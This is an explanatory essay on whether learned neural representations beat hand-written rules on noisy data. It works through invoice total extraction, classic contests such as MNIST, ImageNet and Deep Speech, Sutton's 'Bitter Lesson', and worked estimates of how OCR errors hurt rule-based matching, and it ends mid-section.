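# Learned representations and hand-engineered rules on noisy, complex data: why learning can win, and what the argument rests on

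## The systems being compared, on one example: reading the total from a scanned invoice

Programmers have two broad ways to build software that extracts facts from messy input such as a scanned page, a recording or a website. They can write the rules themselves, or they can collect examples with the right answers attached and use a training procedure to set the numbers inside a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Networks have won well-known contests in image recognition and translation, and many engineers argue from those wins that learning generally beats hand-written rules wherever the input is noisy, ambiguous and full of exceptions.

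That argument combines several claims. Reading invoices is a good example for examining them separately, because people have built every kind of system for it, from text patterns to general-purpose AI models. Researchers call the task key information extraction. *Deep Learning based Key Information Extraction from Business Documents* (2024), a systematic review, covers 96 deep-learning approaches to it from 2017 to 2023.

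### The invoice, and how to score an answer

Suppose a tool supplier posts a printed invoice to a customer, whose accounts office scans it. The lower right corner has five lines: Subtotal 1,040.00; VAT 208.00; Total 1,248.00; Deposit received 200.00; TOTAL DUE 1,048.00. The accounts software needs only the last amount, 1,048.00.

The scan is a grid of pixels with no characters in it. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into characters, and OCR engines commonly return the position of each word as well. The usual measure of their mistakes is the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. If OCR reads "TOTAL DUE" as "T0TAL DUE", with a zero for the first O, one of the nine characters (counting the space) is wrong, so the rate for that phrase is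 about 11%. Errors count equally wherever they fall, so a wrong letter in the supplier's slogan raises the rate as much as a wrong digit in the amount.

The measures for extracted values are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of systems for reading cheques, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct values and 686 wrong ones for the date field. Its recall was 0.99 and its precision was 304/990, or 0.31. The ordinary average of the two is 0.65, but F1 is 0.47. Scoring is often strict. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*, count a field as wrong if the system misses a single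 character.

### Version 1: a hand-written rule

A rule is an explicit condition and action written into a program, such as a text pattern or a threshold. Here the program searches the OCR text for "TOTAL DUE", lists every string on the page formatted as an amount, and returns the one nearest to those words. On the tool supplier's invoice, it returns 1,048.00. It needs no training examples, and a programmer can see at once why it gave that answer.

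*Attend, Copy, Parse* (Palm, Laws and Winther, 2018) describes nearly the same pattern, a decimal number to the right of the word "total", and adds that such patterns often don't work on other suppliers' layouts. Some firms instead fix the coordinates of each field, but *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) points out that every new layout then needs a new template.

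The rule can fail even on a familiar layout, and different causes need different fixes. One cause is noise, which is corruption of the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. When OCR misreads "TOTAL DUE" as "T0TAL DUE", the search finds no match, but the customer still owes 1,048.00. In *Representation Learning for Information Extraction from Form-like Documents*, Majumder, Potti and colleagues (2020) traced one of their system's errors to a scan in which OCR had lost the word "Date" just above the date.

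Text is ambiguous when the same words require different answers in different contexts. The line "Total 1,248.00" gives the amount due on an invoice without a deposit, but not on this one, which has a deposit. A cleaner scan would not help, because only the rest of the page shows whether the total is the amount due.

An exception is a case that a general rule gets wrong and that needs its own treatment. Suppose the customer paid by card when ordering, and the invoice is marked PAID and has no "due" line. The right answer is zero, which appears nowhere on the page. Palm and colleagues found the same problem with tax in real data, where many documents with zero tax do not print the zero.

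A programmer can patch all of these by making the rules accept a zero for an O, subtract deposits, and check for PAID. The case for learning depends on how many such patches real invoices require and whether the patches interfere with one another.

### Version 2: hand-made features with learned weights

A hand-made feature is a quantity that a person decided to compute from the input, whose weight may then be learned from data. For every amount on the page, the program could compute x₁, which is 1 if the word "due" stands on the same line and 0 otherwise; x₂, the distance down the page from 0 to 1; and x₃, the amount divided by the largest amount on the page. It adds them up with weights,

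s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b,

turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and returns the amount with the highest one. For 1,048.00 the features x₁ and x₃ are 1 and 0.84; for 1,248.00 they are 0 and 1. Training on labelled invoices sets the weights and the constant b. A misread keyword no longer has to sink the answer, because position and size still count towards the score.

*CloudScan* (Palm, Winther and Laws, 2017) describes in detail a system of this kind that the invoicing company Tradeshift ran. Its designers chose thirty features, including margins, alignment, whether the text parses as an amount, and whether the number is the product of two others on its line. They then added the features of the nearest neighbours above, below, left and right. CloudScan is also a pipeline, meaning that each stage passes its output to the next. The stages are text extraction, splitting into short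 word sequences, feature calculation, classification, selection of the final values, and output. An OCR error in the first stage carries through all the later ones.

On the invoice total, this version scored an F1 of 0.927 when it could have seen the sender's layout in training and 0.840 when it could not. We can't conclude from these figures that learned weights beat rules, because Palm and colleagues could not compare CloudScan with earlier rule-based and template-based systems, whose data were private and whose tests differed too much. Learned weights alone also don't solve the problem of new layouts. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) cites an earlier system that fed word statistics and custom features to a standard classifier. That system's precision was 91.86% on layouts from its training data and 67.20%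 on a new one.

### Version 3: a network that learns its own features

Now the programmer drops the list of features and gives a network the OCR words and their coordinates. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function (replacing negative results with zero, for instance) and passes the results on. The weights start out random. For a labelled invoice the network outputs a probability for each amount, and a loss function turns the gap between that output and the right answer into a single number L. Calculus gives, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the downhill direction,

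w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size, and repeats this over many thousands of examples.

Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute. Training pushes them towards numbers that separate amounts due from other amounts, because the last layer can use only what they pass on. If the training invoices contain enough examples of "Total due", "Balance payable" and "T0TAL DUE", the middle layers come to produce similar numbers for all three, because all three require the same output. These numbers are a learned representation, which is an internal description of an input that a network forms by training.

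Palm and colleagues examined the representations learned by the network they built for CloudScan. The two nearest neighbours of "Total" were "TOTAL" and "Betrag", German for "amount", though no one had given the network a dictionary. Their list of neighbours also puts "ex.Vat" next to "Brutto", German for "gross", so words with close representations don't always share a meaning.

That network replaced CloudScan's classifier and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. It was recurrent, so it processed the words in reading order and carried information from one to the next. On the total, it scored barely higher than version 2 for familiar layouts (0.932 against 0.927) and clearly higher for new ones (0.896 against 0.840). It still received many of the hand-made features, which puts it somewhere between versions 2 and 3. The most useful result is a control showing that the network's advantage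 depended on its recurrent layer, which let it use the surrounding words. When the team swapped that layer for an ordinary one of equal size, average F1 over eight fields on new layouts fell from 0.840 to 0.702, below the 0.788 of the hand-made features with their engineered context.

Majumder and colleagues built a system closer to a pure version 3. Their network receives the words near each candidate amount and those words' positions, but not the amount itself. On 595 invoices with unfamiliar layouts, it reached an F1 of 0.801 for the amount due and 0.858 for the total. A simpler network without the word positions scored 0.800 and 0.834. Both networks learned their representations, so the test does not show how either would compare with version 2.

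### Version 4: from the image to the amount

End-to-end training adjusts every stage from raw input to final answer together, using only the final answer as the target. Here the input is the scan and the target is "1048.00", with no label showing where that number appears on the page. This is practical because accounts staff already produce the training data when they type in the totals for their work.

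Palm and colleagues trained their Attend, Copy, Parse network on 1.15 million invoices with such typed-in values. The network took OCR text as part of its input, so the joint training covered only the steps after OCR. On invoices from new suppliers, it got 81% of totals right, while Tradeshift's production system, a version 2 design, got 85%. With its hand-written check that subtotal, tax and total add up switched off, the production system fell to 77%, below the network's score. On invoice numbers, where no such check applies, the network got 87% right and the production system 78%.

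Donut, a system by Kim and colleagues, extracts fields directly from pixels, with no OCR stage. On a public set of receipts it scored an F1 of 84.1, against 78.9 for the best OCR-based system. But Donut had first been trained to transcribe 11 million scanned pages and 2 million artificial ones, and a commercial OCR engine supplied the transcriptions for the scanned pages. The OCR-based systems were pretrained differently or less, so the five-point difference can't be attributed to end-to-end training alone.

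### Version 5: a pretrained model and an instruction

Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before using any data from the task at hand. With a pretrained model, the accounts office collects no labelled invoices. It sends the model the scan with an instruction such as "Return the amount payable now".

Accuracy on this task varies widely between models. In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models the same instruction template. On synthetic English invoices, Gemini-3-Pro reached an F1 of 87.06 and GPT-5 reached 57.50, counting only exact matches over all fields. The paper's example errors would be familiar to someone who writes extraction rules. They include a tax of 2.32 returned as 4.32 and a net total given as the gross amount.

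Gómez and Sánchez found that two older models, given only instructions, reached F1 scores of 78% and 83% on Spanish electricity invoices. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores to between 95% and 98%, on layouts other than those in the examples. The invoices were synthetic digital files without scanning noise, so the result is relevant to varied layouts but hardly at all to misread characters.

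### Four moves, four claims

Moving from each version to the next is a separate claim, and each needs its own evidence.

| Move | What is claimed to help | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Learned weights | The same conditions, with weights set by hand and with weights fitted to data |
| 2 to 3 | Learned features | The same OCR text and labels, with a person's features and with the network's own |
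| 3 to 4 | End-to-end training | The same stages, trained separately and trained together |
| 4 to 5 | Pretraining | The same network, with and without general training beforehand |

Published comparisons are often between systems several rows apart, which differ in more than one way. In the cheque test of *Beyond Accuracy*, OCR followed by text patterns scored an F1 of 0.721 on the amount, and GPT-5 scored 0.970. GPT-4.1 scored 0.994 from OCR text and 0.963 from the image. These results support replacing the text patterns with a pretrained model and, for this field, weakly support keeping the OCR.

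Results differ for other documents and models. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf models on two sets of business documents from the software company SAP. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored somewhat higher with images than with OCR text (mean F1 of 76.8 against 74.1), while Pixtral Large scored much lower with images (63.1 against 73.3).

### Human design inside the networks

People make design decisions in all five versions. In a network, these decisions concern the architecture, the data and the objective. Majumder and colleagues decided, based on their judgement of how invoices look, that the relevant neighbourhood of an amount extends to the left edge of the page and about a tenth of the page height upwards. Kim and colleagues wrote a generator that lays out Donut's artificial training pages by simple rules. They also chose to pretrain Donut to transcribe pages in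 reading order, after finding that alternatives such as image captioning gained little.

With a pretrained model, people do some of the design by writing the prompt. Shen and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's mean score from 76.8 to 78.9 by rewording the prompt and clarifying the field descriptions, without changing the model. The prompt in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, defines net, tax, gross and amount due individually because models commonly confuse them. It also includes a rule, written in English instead of code, that if an invoice prints only one total, the model should use that figure for both the gross amount and the amount due.

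## Setting out the claim and the contests behind it

Most of the invoice comparisons are recent, and few isolate the effect of a single change. The general belief that learning wins is older and comes largely from contests on handwriting, photographs and speech between 1998 and 2014.

### The claim

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, made an early and forceful case for it. They argued that handwriting and speech vary so much that an accurate recogniser is almost impossible to build entirely by hand. Most systems of the time therefore followed version 2, feeding hand-made features to a trained classifier. Such a classifier can use only what the features preserve, so its accuracy depends largely on how well the designer chose them, and each new problem requires a new choice. LeCun and colleagues doubted that designers capture all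 the relevant information in an input. They proposed training a network directly on pixels, and training the other stages of a document reader along with it.

They also expected systems to improve and to rely more on learning as data became plentiful and computers became faster. At its strongest, the claim is that a network trained on raw input will beat any system of human-designed rules or features wherever the input is noisy, ambiguous and full of exceptions, and that its lead will keep growing.

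### Handwritten digits and bank cheques

The paper's digit test used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The team's convolutional network, LeNet-5, misread 0.95% of the test digits. Adding 540,000 randomly distorted copies to the training set lowered its error rate to 0.8%. Three smaller networks working together misread 0.7%. A linear classifier misread 12%, and a program that looked up the most similar training images misread 5.0%. Support vector machines, a different learning method, misread between 0.8% and 1.4%. These figures are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, so the best results were nearly tied.

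LeCun and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks eliminate the need for hand-made feature extractors. Their digit test can't establish this because it included only methods that work directly on pixels. The closest to hand design was deslanting, a preprocessing step that shears each digit until it stands upright. Deslanting cut the error of a plain network with one hidden layer of 300 units from 4.7% to 1.6%, while training the same network on artificially distorted digits cut it only to 3.6%.

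Noise was a small part of the work. The team trained a version of LeNet-5 on digits in which each pixel had a one in ten chance of being inverted, and published examples of cluttered characters that it read correctly. They didn't report an error rate for these characters or compare the network with another method on them.

The same paper describes a commercial cheque reader. It had to find the amount among other strings of digits, such as the cheque number and the date, then cut it into characters, read them, and choose an interpretation that formed a valid amount. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%, leaving those for human operators. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. Banks considered a reader worth having once it read half of all cheques with under 1% error. Several US banks used this one from June 1996.

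The system still relied heavily on hand design. Hand-written heuristics found the candidate amounts and the possible cuts between characters. One heuristic drew imaginary lines down from the top of the field and bent them around any ink they met. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement to a bigger network with more training data, to better use of the grammar of amounts, and to engineers now being able to test heuristics and adjust settings easily. They called the contribution of training the stages together "only minor" because it had adjusted few of the parameters.

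Their experiment on words written with an electronic pen is better evidence for end-to-end training. They first trained the network on single characters, then trained it jointly with the stage that assembles characters into words, using 3,500 whole words. After the joint training, the share of misread words fell from 4.6% to 3.2% with a dictionary of 25,461 words, and from 22.5% to 17% without one. The extra training alone may account for some of the gain.

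By 2026, classifying the MNIST digits is a beginner's exercise, and some general-purpose models read almost every amount correctly on the cheque test in *Beyond Accuracy*.

### Photographs: ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled images. Its annual contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A system could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

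In the official results from ImageNet (2012), a convolutional network from the University of Toronto won with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, the ISI team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The network had 60 million parameters and took raw pixel values as input. It trained for about a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

ISI used four kinds of hand-made feature. SIFT describes the directions of edges in small patches, CSIFT adds colour, LBP describes texture, and GIST summarises the layout of a scene. The team condensed each kind into a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector, trained a linear classifier on each, and added up the classifiers' scores. This is version 2 again, so the contest was between two learning systems. Two of ISI's entries differed only in how they combined the four scores, so comparing them gives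 a small test of learned weights. A plain sum gave an error of 26.95%, and a sum with learned weights gave 26.17%.

The closest thing to a hand-written rule was in a separate task on dog breeds. A team from the University of Jena located a dog's head by searching for three circles arranged in a triangle, meant to be the eyes and nose. They reported that the method didn't work on dark fur or in bad light.

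The famous margin of 15.3% against ISI's 26.2% slightly overstates the gap, because the Toronto team had trained that entry with extra images from another ImageNet release. With only the supplied images it scored 16.4%, which reduces the gap from 10.9 points to 9.8. That is still far more than hand-made features had gained in the preceding years. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The advantage also held on the 2010 test data, where Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error of 18.9%, more than nine points below that year's winner. In 2013, the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks.

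According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the contest's classification track after the winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person on the same task.

### Speech: from the acoustic pipeline to Deep Speech

A traditional speech recogniser is a long pipeline. Experts design features of the sound, an acoustic model relates them to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and a dictionary lists the phonemes in each word. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, links the sounds in order, and a language model then favours likely strings of words. By 2014 many of the best pipelines already used a neural network as the acoustic model.

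*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of this with one recurrent network. The network takes a spectrogram, which records the energy at each frequency over time, and outputs a probability for each letter at each moment. Training needs only recordings and their transcripts, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins. A separate language model still corrects the output, for example by changing "bostin" to "boston". People still chose the frequency bands and, for telephone speech, adjusted the input for each speaker.

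The standard test was a set of recorded telephone conversations called Switchboard Hub5'00. Its measure is the word error rate, which works like the character error rate but counts words. Deep Speech scored 16.0%, against 18.4% for the best published pipeline. But it had trained on 2,300 hours of speech, while many researchers used only 300. Another team's pipeline makes a better comparison because it had a version for each quantity of data:

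| Training speech | Pipeline with a neural acoustic model | Deep Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard only (300 hours) | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| 2,000 hours (pipeline) or 2,300 hours (Deep Speech) | 19.9% | 16.0% |

End-to-end training lost on the small dataset but won on the large one. Part of the gain came from model size, though, since the larger Deep Speech system combined four networks and the smaller used only one.

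The noise test is the most relevant one here. Hannun and colleagues recorded 100 utterances from ten speakers in noisy places, such as a crowded cafeteria and a car in the rain, along with 100 clean ones. They compared Deep Speech with four commercial services and scored only the utterances for which every service returned an answer. On the 82 noisy utterances, Deep Speech got 19.1% of words wrong, while Google's service, the best of the four, got 30.5% wrong. On the 94 clean ones, both got about 6.6% wrong. Deep Speech therefore beat Google only on noisy speech, as we would expect if the claim is right. However, the test was small, the team that built Deep Speech also designed it, and it doesn't show how much the commercial services relied on hand-engineered parts.

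A control experiment suggests that the system's robustness came from people who knew what noise it would meet and put that noise into the training data. The team trained one network on 5,000 hours of speech and another on the same speech with noise added. Their error rates were almost equal on clean utterances, at 9.2% and 9.0%, but on 100 noisy ones the network trained without noise scored 28.7% and the other 22.6%. Both networks learned from raw input, so that can't explain the difference. The team collected many short noise clips from public videos, because a network might memorise a repeated one, and discarded clips whose frequencies didn't resemble real noisy recordings. They also played loud noise into speakers' headphones during recording, since people change their voices to talk over noise.

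*Deep Speech 2* (2015) credits its further gains to more data and larger models. It also reports good speech recognisers for English and Mandarin, built with "essentially no expert knowledge of the languages", which supports the complaint of LeCun and colleagues that hand design has to start again for every problem. By 2026, neural networks trained on much more audio transcribe speech in ordinary dictation and captioning products.

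### Sutton's argument is about computation

The most cited text for the general claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first, but slightly beyond the length of a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those built around human knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can use more computation almost without limit.

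"The Bitter Lesson" takes its examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay never mentions noise, and chess and Go have none, since the program has the exact position of every piece. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of moves, and learning played little part in it.

The two arguments make different predictions. Let E_H be the error of a hand-built system and E_L(C) the error of a learned one that uses computation C. Sutton predicts that E_L(C) will drop below E_H once C is large enough, on clean data as well as noisy. The argument from noise holds C fixed, varies the amount of noise ν, and predicts that E_H(ν) rises faster than E_L(ν). A learned system's win on clean data could therefore confirm Sutton's view without testing the argument from noise. A hand-built system could also beat a learned one on noisy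 data this year without refuting Sutton, who grants that human knowledge "always helps in the short term".

The essay comes closest to discussing exceptions in its last paragraph, where Sutton says the outside world is endlessly complex and that people should build in only methods for finding that complexity. He offers no measurements to support this.

The short term matters to the accounts office because it needs a system to read its invoices now and can't wait for computation to get cheaper. Unlike in 2019, it can now rent a pretrained model, for which someone else has already done the training computation.

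### Replies, and a test on data

Rogers (2026), in a contribution to the machine-learning conference ICLR, distinguishes a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. The contests above fit the soft reading but can't establish the hard one. Rogers also asks whose knowledge a language model uses. These models learn from text people wrote, so human knowledge enters through the data instead of the program. This weakens the analogy with Go, where a program can generate its own examples by playing against itself.

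Sutton has a similar complaint about language models. In a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that reinforcement learning takes a very different point of view from theirs and that the field is "subject to bandwagons and fashions". According to the technology news site The Decoder, Sutton holds that current models have their knowledge programmed in at design time, contrary to the essay, and wants agents that keep learning from experience. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that he gave a lecture there in May 2026 on his vision for superintelligence, a goal for which he has called large-scale pretraining a "dead end". Citing the essay in favour of pretraining therefore goes against its author's own reading, though his objections don't imply that a pretrained model reads invoices badly.

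An essay from Brown University (2026) accepts that the lesson has held in computer vision but suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the quantity. Developers have used fewer than a million examples to train models that generate 3D objects, and 150,000 to train a model for CT scans. The essay says this apparent efficiency needs more measurement.

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tested the idea on a sample of about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. They had three language models score each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five aspects of Sutton's lesson, then compared the scores with the papers' citations. The overall score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations in most years before 2015, but over 15% in some later years. For papers from 2016, each extra point for preferring learning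 to engineering was associated with about 1.9 times as many citations, other scores being equal.

Search, the other half of the lesson, did worse. From 2016 to 2021, papers that scored higher for preferring search to hand-made heuristics had fewer citations. The five scores overlap heavily, so the estimates of their separate effects are unreliable. More fundamentally, citations measure what researchers found interesting or useful to cite. They would rise for papers on learning if learning were merely fashionable, so the study can't establish which approach is more accurate.

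### What the winners had besides learning

The winning networks usually came with more data, more computation or more tuning. Tuning is the easiest to overlook because tables of results show little of it. LeNet-5 took years of tuning. LeCun and colleagues had an earlier network, LeNet-1, in 1989. After rival methods overtook it, they ran a series of experiments on architecture and studied the recognition errors before arriving at LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. A hand-made system given the same attention might have improved too.

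In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tried to compare hand-made features and networks on equal terms. They suspected that part of the networks' lead came from large datasets, GPUs and data augmentation (adding cropped or mirrored copies of the images), which might also help hand-made features. They computed Fisher vectors from SIFT and colour features, took learned representations from convolutional networks, and trained the same type of linear classifier on each. Augmentation improved the hand-made features about as much as it improved the networks, so a comparison that gives it only to the network overstates the value of learned features. The networks in this test still had a large advantage because they were pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images.

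Convolution is another advantage that came from design rather than learning. Each unit in LeNet-5's first layer takes input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The layer applies the same 25 weights and one constant at every position, and it does this with six different sets of weights, so it has 6 × (25 + 1) = 156 adjustable numbers for 122,304 connections. The designers assumed that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting elsewhere. They also drew the network's target outputs by hand, as small stylised pictures of each character.

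The digit test gives a rough measure of how much these assumptions help. On the same undistorted training images, plain networks with two hidden layers misread about 3% of digits, while LeNet-5 misread 0.95%. Yet ordinary support vector machines had error rates of 1.1% to 1.4% without any built-in knowledge of images. They would have done equally well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way.

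Some engineers call architecture design a new form of feature engineering, and they have a point, since people still decide what a network can easily learn. But a convolution encodes much less about the task than a hand-made feature such as "the word 'due' is on the same line". The same design worked for digits and for photographs of dogs, and the networks learned the rest in training. Sutton lists convolution among the few things that modern vision networks keep built in.

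### What a fair contest would hold fixed

A contest would have to give both sides the same training examples, including any pretraining and augmentation, the same test set, and similar computation and tuning time to show that learned features caused a win. Sutton could object to fixing the computation, because he sees the ability to use more of it as the advantage of learning. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to choose a system, since a buyer should compare what each approach achieves for the same total cost, including the wages of the people who design features or label data. But the computation has to stay fixed if the aim is to explain why a network won.

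None of the contests meets the whole standard, but several come close on one point.

| Comparison | Same on both sides | Other differences | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 2012, supplied images only | Labelled images, test set | Computation, augmentation, architecture | Learned features and end-to-end training together |
| Chatfield and colleagues | Type of classifier, augmentation, test sets | Pretraining on ImageNet | Learned features and pretraining together |
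| Pen-written words | Kind of network, test words | An extra round of training | End-to-end training |
| Switchboard, 2,000 hours or more | Roughly the amount of speech | Number and size of networks | End-to-end training |

ImageNet is the strongest evidence for learning from pixels, because the margin was so large and both sides had the same labelled images. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from learned features and how much from end-to-end training, because the network learned every step from pixels to category at once. In all four comparisons, the losing side also learned from data. A buyer whose current system consists of text patterns and thresholds can't tell from these comparisons how much switching would help, or how much of the current system's error comes from noise.

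## Working out what noise costs a rule

A buyer whose current system consists of text patterns can estimate the damage from noise without comparing the system to a learned one. The damage depends mainly on how often OCR misreads a character and how many characters a pattern has to match.

### Exact and approximate matching

The rule in version 1 searches for "TOTAL DUE", which has nine characters. If OCR misreads each character with probability c, independently of the others, it reads the whole phrase correctly with probability (1 − c)⁹. At a character error rate of 2%, that is 0.98⁹, or about 83%, so the rule misses its keyword on about one invoice in six. At 5%, the probability falls to about 63%, and the rule misses its keyword on more than one invoice in three.

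A programmer defending the rule will reply that nobody has to demand a perfect match. If the program accepts any string with at most one wrong character, it succeeds with probability

(1 − c)⁹ + 9c(1 − c)⁸,

which is 98.7% at a 2% error rate and 92.9% at 5%. The price is false matches, mostly on short keywords. "Tax" and "Fax" differ by one letter, and plenty of invoices print both.

Both calculations assume that errors fall independently, but real errors tend to cluster, as when a crease spoils several letters in a row. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, measured the difference on Greek papyri. They took a handwriting recogniser's output for 373 papyri, with a median character error rate of 22%, and made artificially corrupted copies with the same error rates. A document-type classifier trained on clean text averaged an F1 of 0.82 on the real output and 0.50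 on the copies. The researchers believe this is because real errors come in runs, which leave more of the text intact.

When errors come in runs, exact matching fails less often, but the programmer's reply of tolerating one wrong character helps less. If errors always came in runs of three, at the same overall rate of 2%, "TOTAL DUE" would be read correctly about 93% of the time instead of 83%. But a run that hits the phrase usually spoils two or three characters, so tolerating one wrong character would raise the success rate only to about 94%. To choose a tolerance, the programmer needs a sample of real OCR output as well as the average error rate.

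Ha and Horák (2022), in *Information Extraction from Scanned Invoice Images using Text Analysis and Layout Features*, tested approximate matching in OCRMiner, a rule-based invoice reader. OCRMiner finds a keyword and then looks for a suitable value to its right or below it. To compare a stretch of text with a keyword, it adds up penalties for the edits that separate them. An ordinary edit adds 1, while a common OCR confusion, such as u for v, or a stray space or punctuation mark adds 0.1. The total must stay below 15% of the keyword's length. For "TOTAL DUE" the limit is 1.35, so "T0TAL DUE" passes. For keywords of six characters or fewer, the limit is below 1, which rules out any ordinary edit. This prevents many false matches, but not all. OCRMiner treats t and f as a common confusion, so by these penalties "fax" would still match "tax".

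Ha and Horák developed the system on ten invoices in each language and tested it on 50 more. On the Czech invoices, switching from regular expressions (text patterns) to approximate matching raised the share of correct values from 75.3% to 83.8%. On the English ones, the share rose from 84.2% to 84.9%, a gain of four values out of 621.

After that change, noise was no longer the main problem. OCR errors caused about 10% of the remaining outright mistakes in each language. The system more often mistook a buyer for a seller, or a person's name for a company's. On the Czech invoices, rare layouts also caused more mistakes than OCR did. OCR caused a larger share of the near misses, 12 of 35 in English and 29 of 44 in Czech, typically through a wrong character in an otherwise correct value.

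The same paper compares OCRMiner with InvoiceNet, a public system based on the Attend, Copy, Parse network. After training on 208 English invoices, InvoiceNet got 47% of invoice numbers right, against 98% for OCRMiner. This result is weak evidence about noise, because Palm and colleagues had trained Attend, Copy, Parse on thousands of times as many invoices. InvoiceNet also got no invoice dates right in any of the runs, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

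### Weighing cues instead of requiring them

With approximate matching, the version 1 rule still returns nothing if it can't find its keyword. Version 2 treats the keyword as one cue among several, and a small calculation gives an idea of what that is worth. Suppose the invoice has 21 amounts on it and one is the amount due, so the prior odds for any of them are 1 to 20. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the cue occurs with right amounts than with wrong ones. Let the ratio be 20 for having the keyword on the same line, 6 for bold type and 10 for being the last amount on the page. If the cues are independent, the odds multiply:

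(1/20) × 20 × 6 × 10 = 60.

Odds of 60 to 1 are a probability of about 98%. Now suppose OCR misreads the keyword. A missing keyword counts slightly against an amount, so its ratio becomes 0.5, and the odds fall to

(1/20) × 0.5 × 6 × 10 = 1.5,

a probability of 60%. The program still returns 1,048.00, because no other amount can be as likely, and the low probability gives it a reason to ask a person to check.

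Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The first calculation becomes −3.0 + 3.0 + 1.8 + 2.3 = 4.1, a constant plus one weight per cue, which is the same form as the score s in version 2. That score uses hand-made features, so the ability to work despite a misread keyword is not a reason to prefer learned features.

It isn't much of an argument for learned weights either, because people can set the weights themselves. OCRMiner gives a VAT number a confidence of 1.0 if it finds both the keyword and a string in the right format, 0.8 for the format alone and 0.7 for the keyword alone. Ha and Horák chose these values using their development invoices. Training can improve on such guesses by measuring how often a cue goes missing, which matters more as the number of cues grows.

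Weighing cues also requires a second cue to use when the first is missing. When Ha and Horák removed the keywords from OCRMiner, the share of correct values on English invoices fell from 84.9% to 61.1%. The share fell by between 1 and 7 percentage points for company names, addresses and contacts, but by 97.8 points, to zero, for invoice numbers, because an invoice number without its label looks like any other number.

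### The digits of the amount

Finding the right place on the page doesn't help if OCR has misread the amount there. "1,048.00" has eight characters. If errors are independent, OCR reads all eight correctly 85% of the time at a 2% error rate per character, and 66% of the time at 5%. If it returns 1,043.00, the text contains an ordinary amount in the expected place, and neither a rule nor a network can recover the 8 from that string alone.

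To correct a misread digit, a rule needs something else on the page that repeats or implies it. On the tool supplier's invoice, the total minus the deposit is 1,248.00 − 200.00 = 1,048.00, so a single line of code can find and correct the error. Tradeshift's check on its totals relied on the same kind of redundancy. Formats can help too. In *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), a study of automated data entry, accuracy on international bank account numbers (IBANs) was 0.80, and many of the errors came from confusing 0 with O. Each country's IBAN format specifies which positions must hold digits, so a rule can settle some of these cases.

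In these examples, the hand-written rule is the part of the system that repairs the noise. A network that skips the OCR stage can instead use the shape of the digit in the image.

### How a learned representation can absorb noise

The case for learned features has to rest on something other than weighing cues. One candidate is that a network's layers filter noise out. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013), in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this effect in speech recognition. Suppose a little noise changes the input of one layer by a small amount δ. The layer's output then changes by approximately

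δ′ ≈ D Wᵀ δ,

where W holds the layer's weights and D holds the slope of each unit's response. In their networks, a unit's output v lies between 0 and 1 and its slope is v(1 − v). The slope is therefore at most 0.25, and it is close to zero for units that are nearly off or fully on. Most weights were small as well. In a network with six hidden layers, 98% of the weights beyond the input layer were below 0.5 in size.

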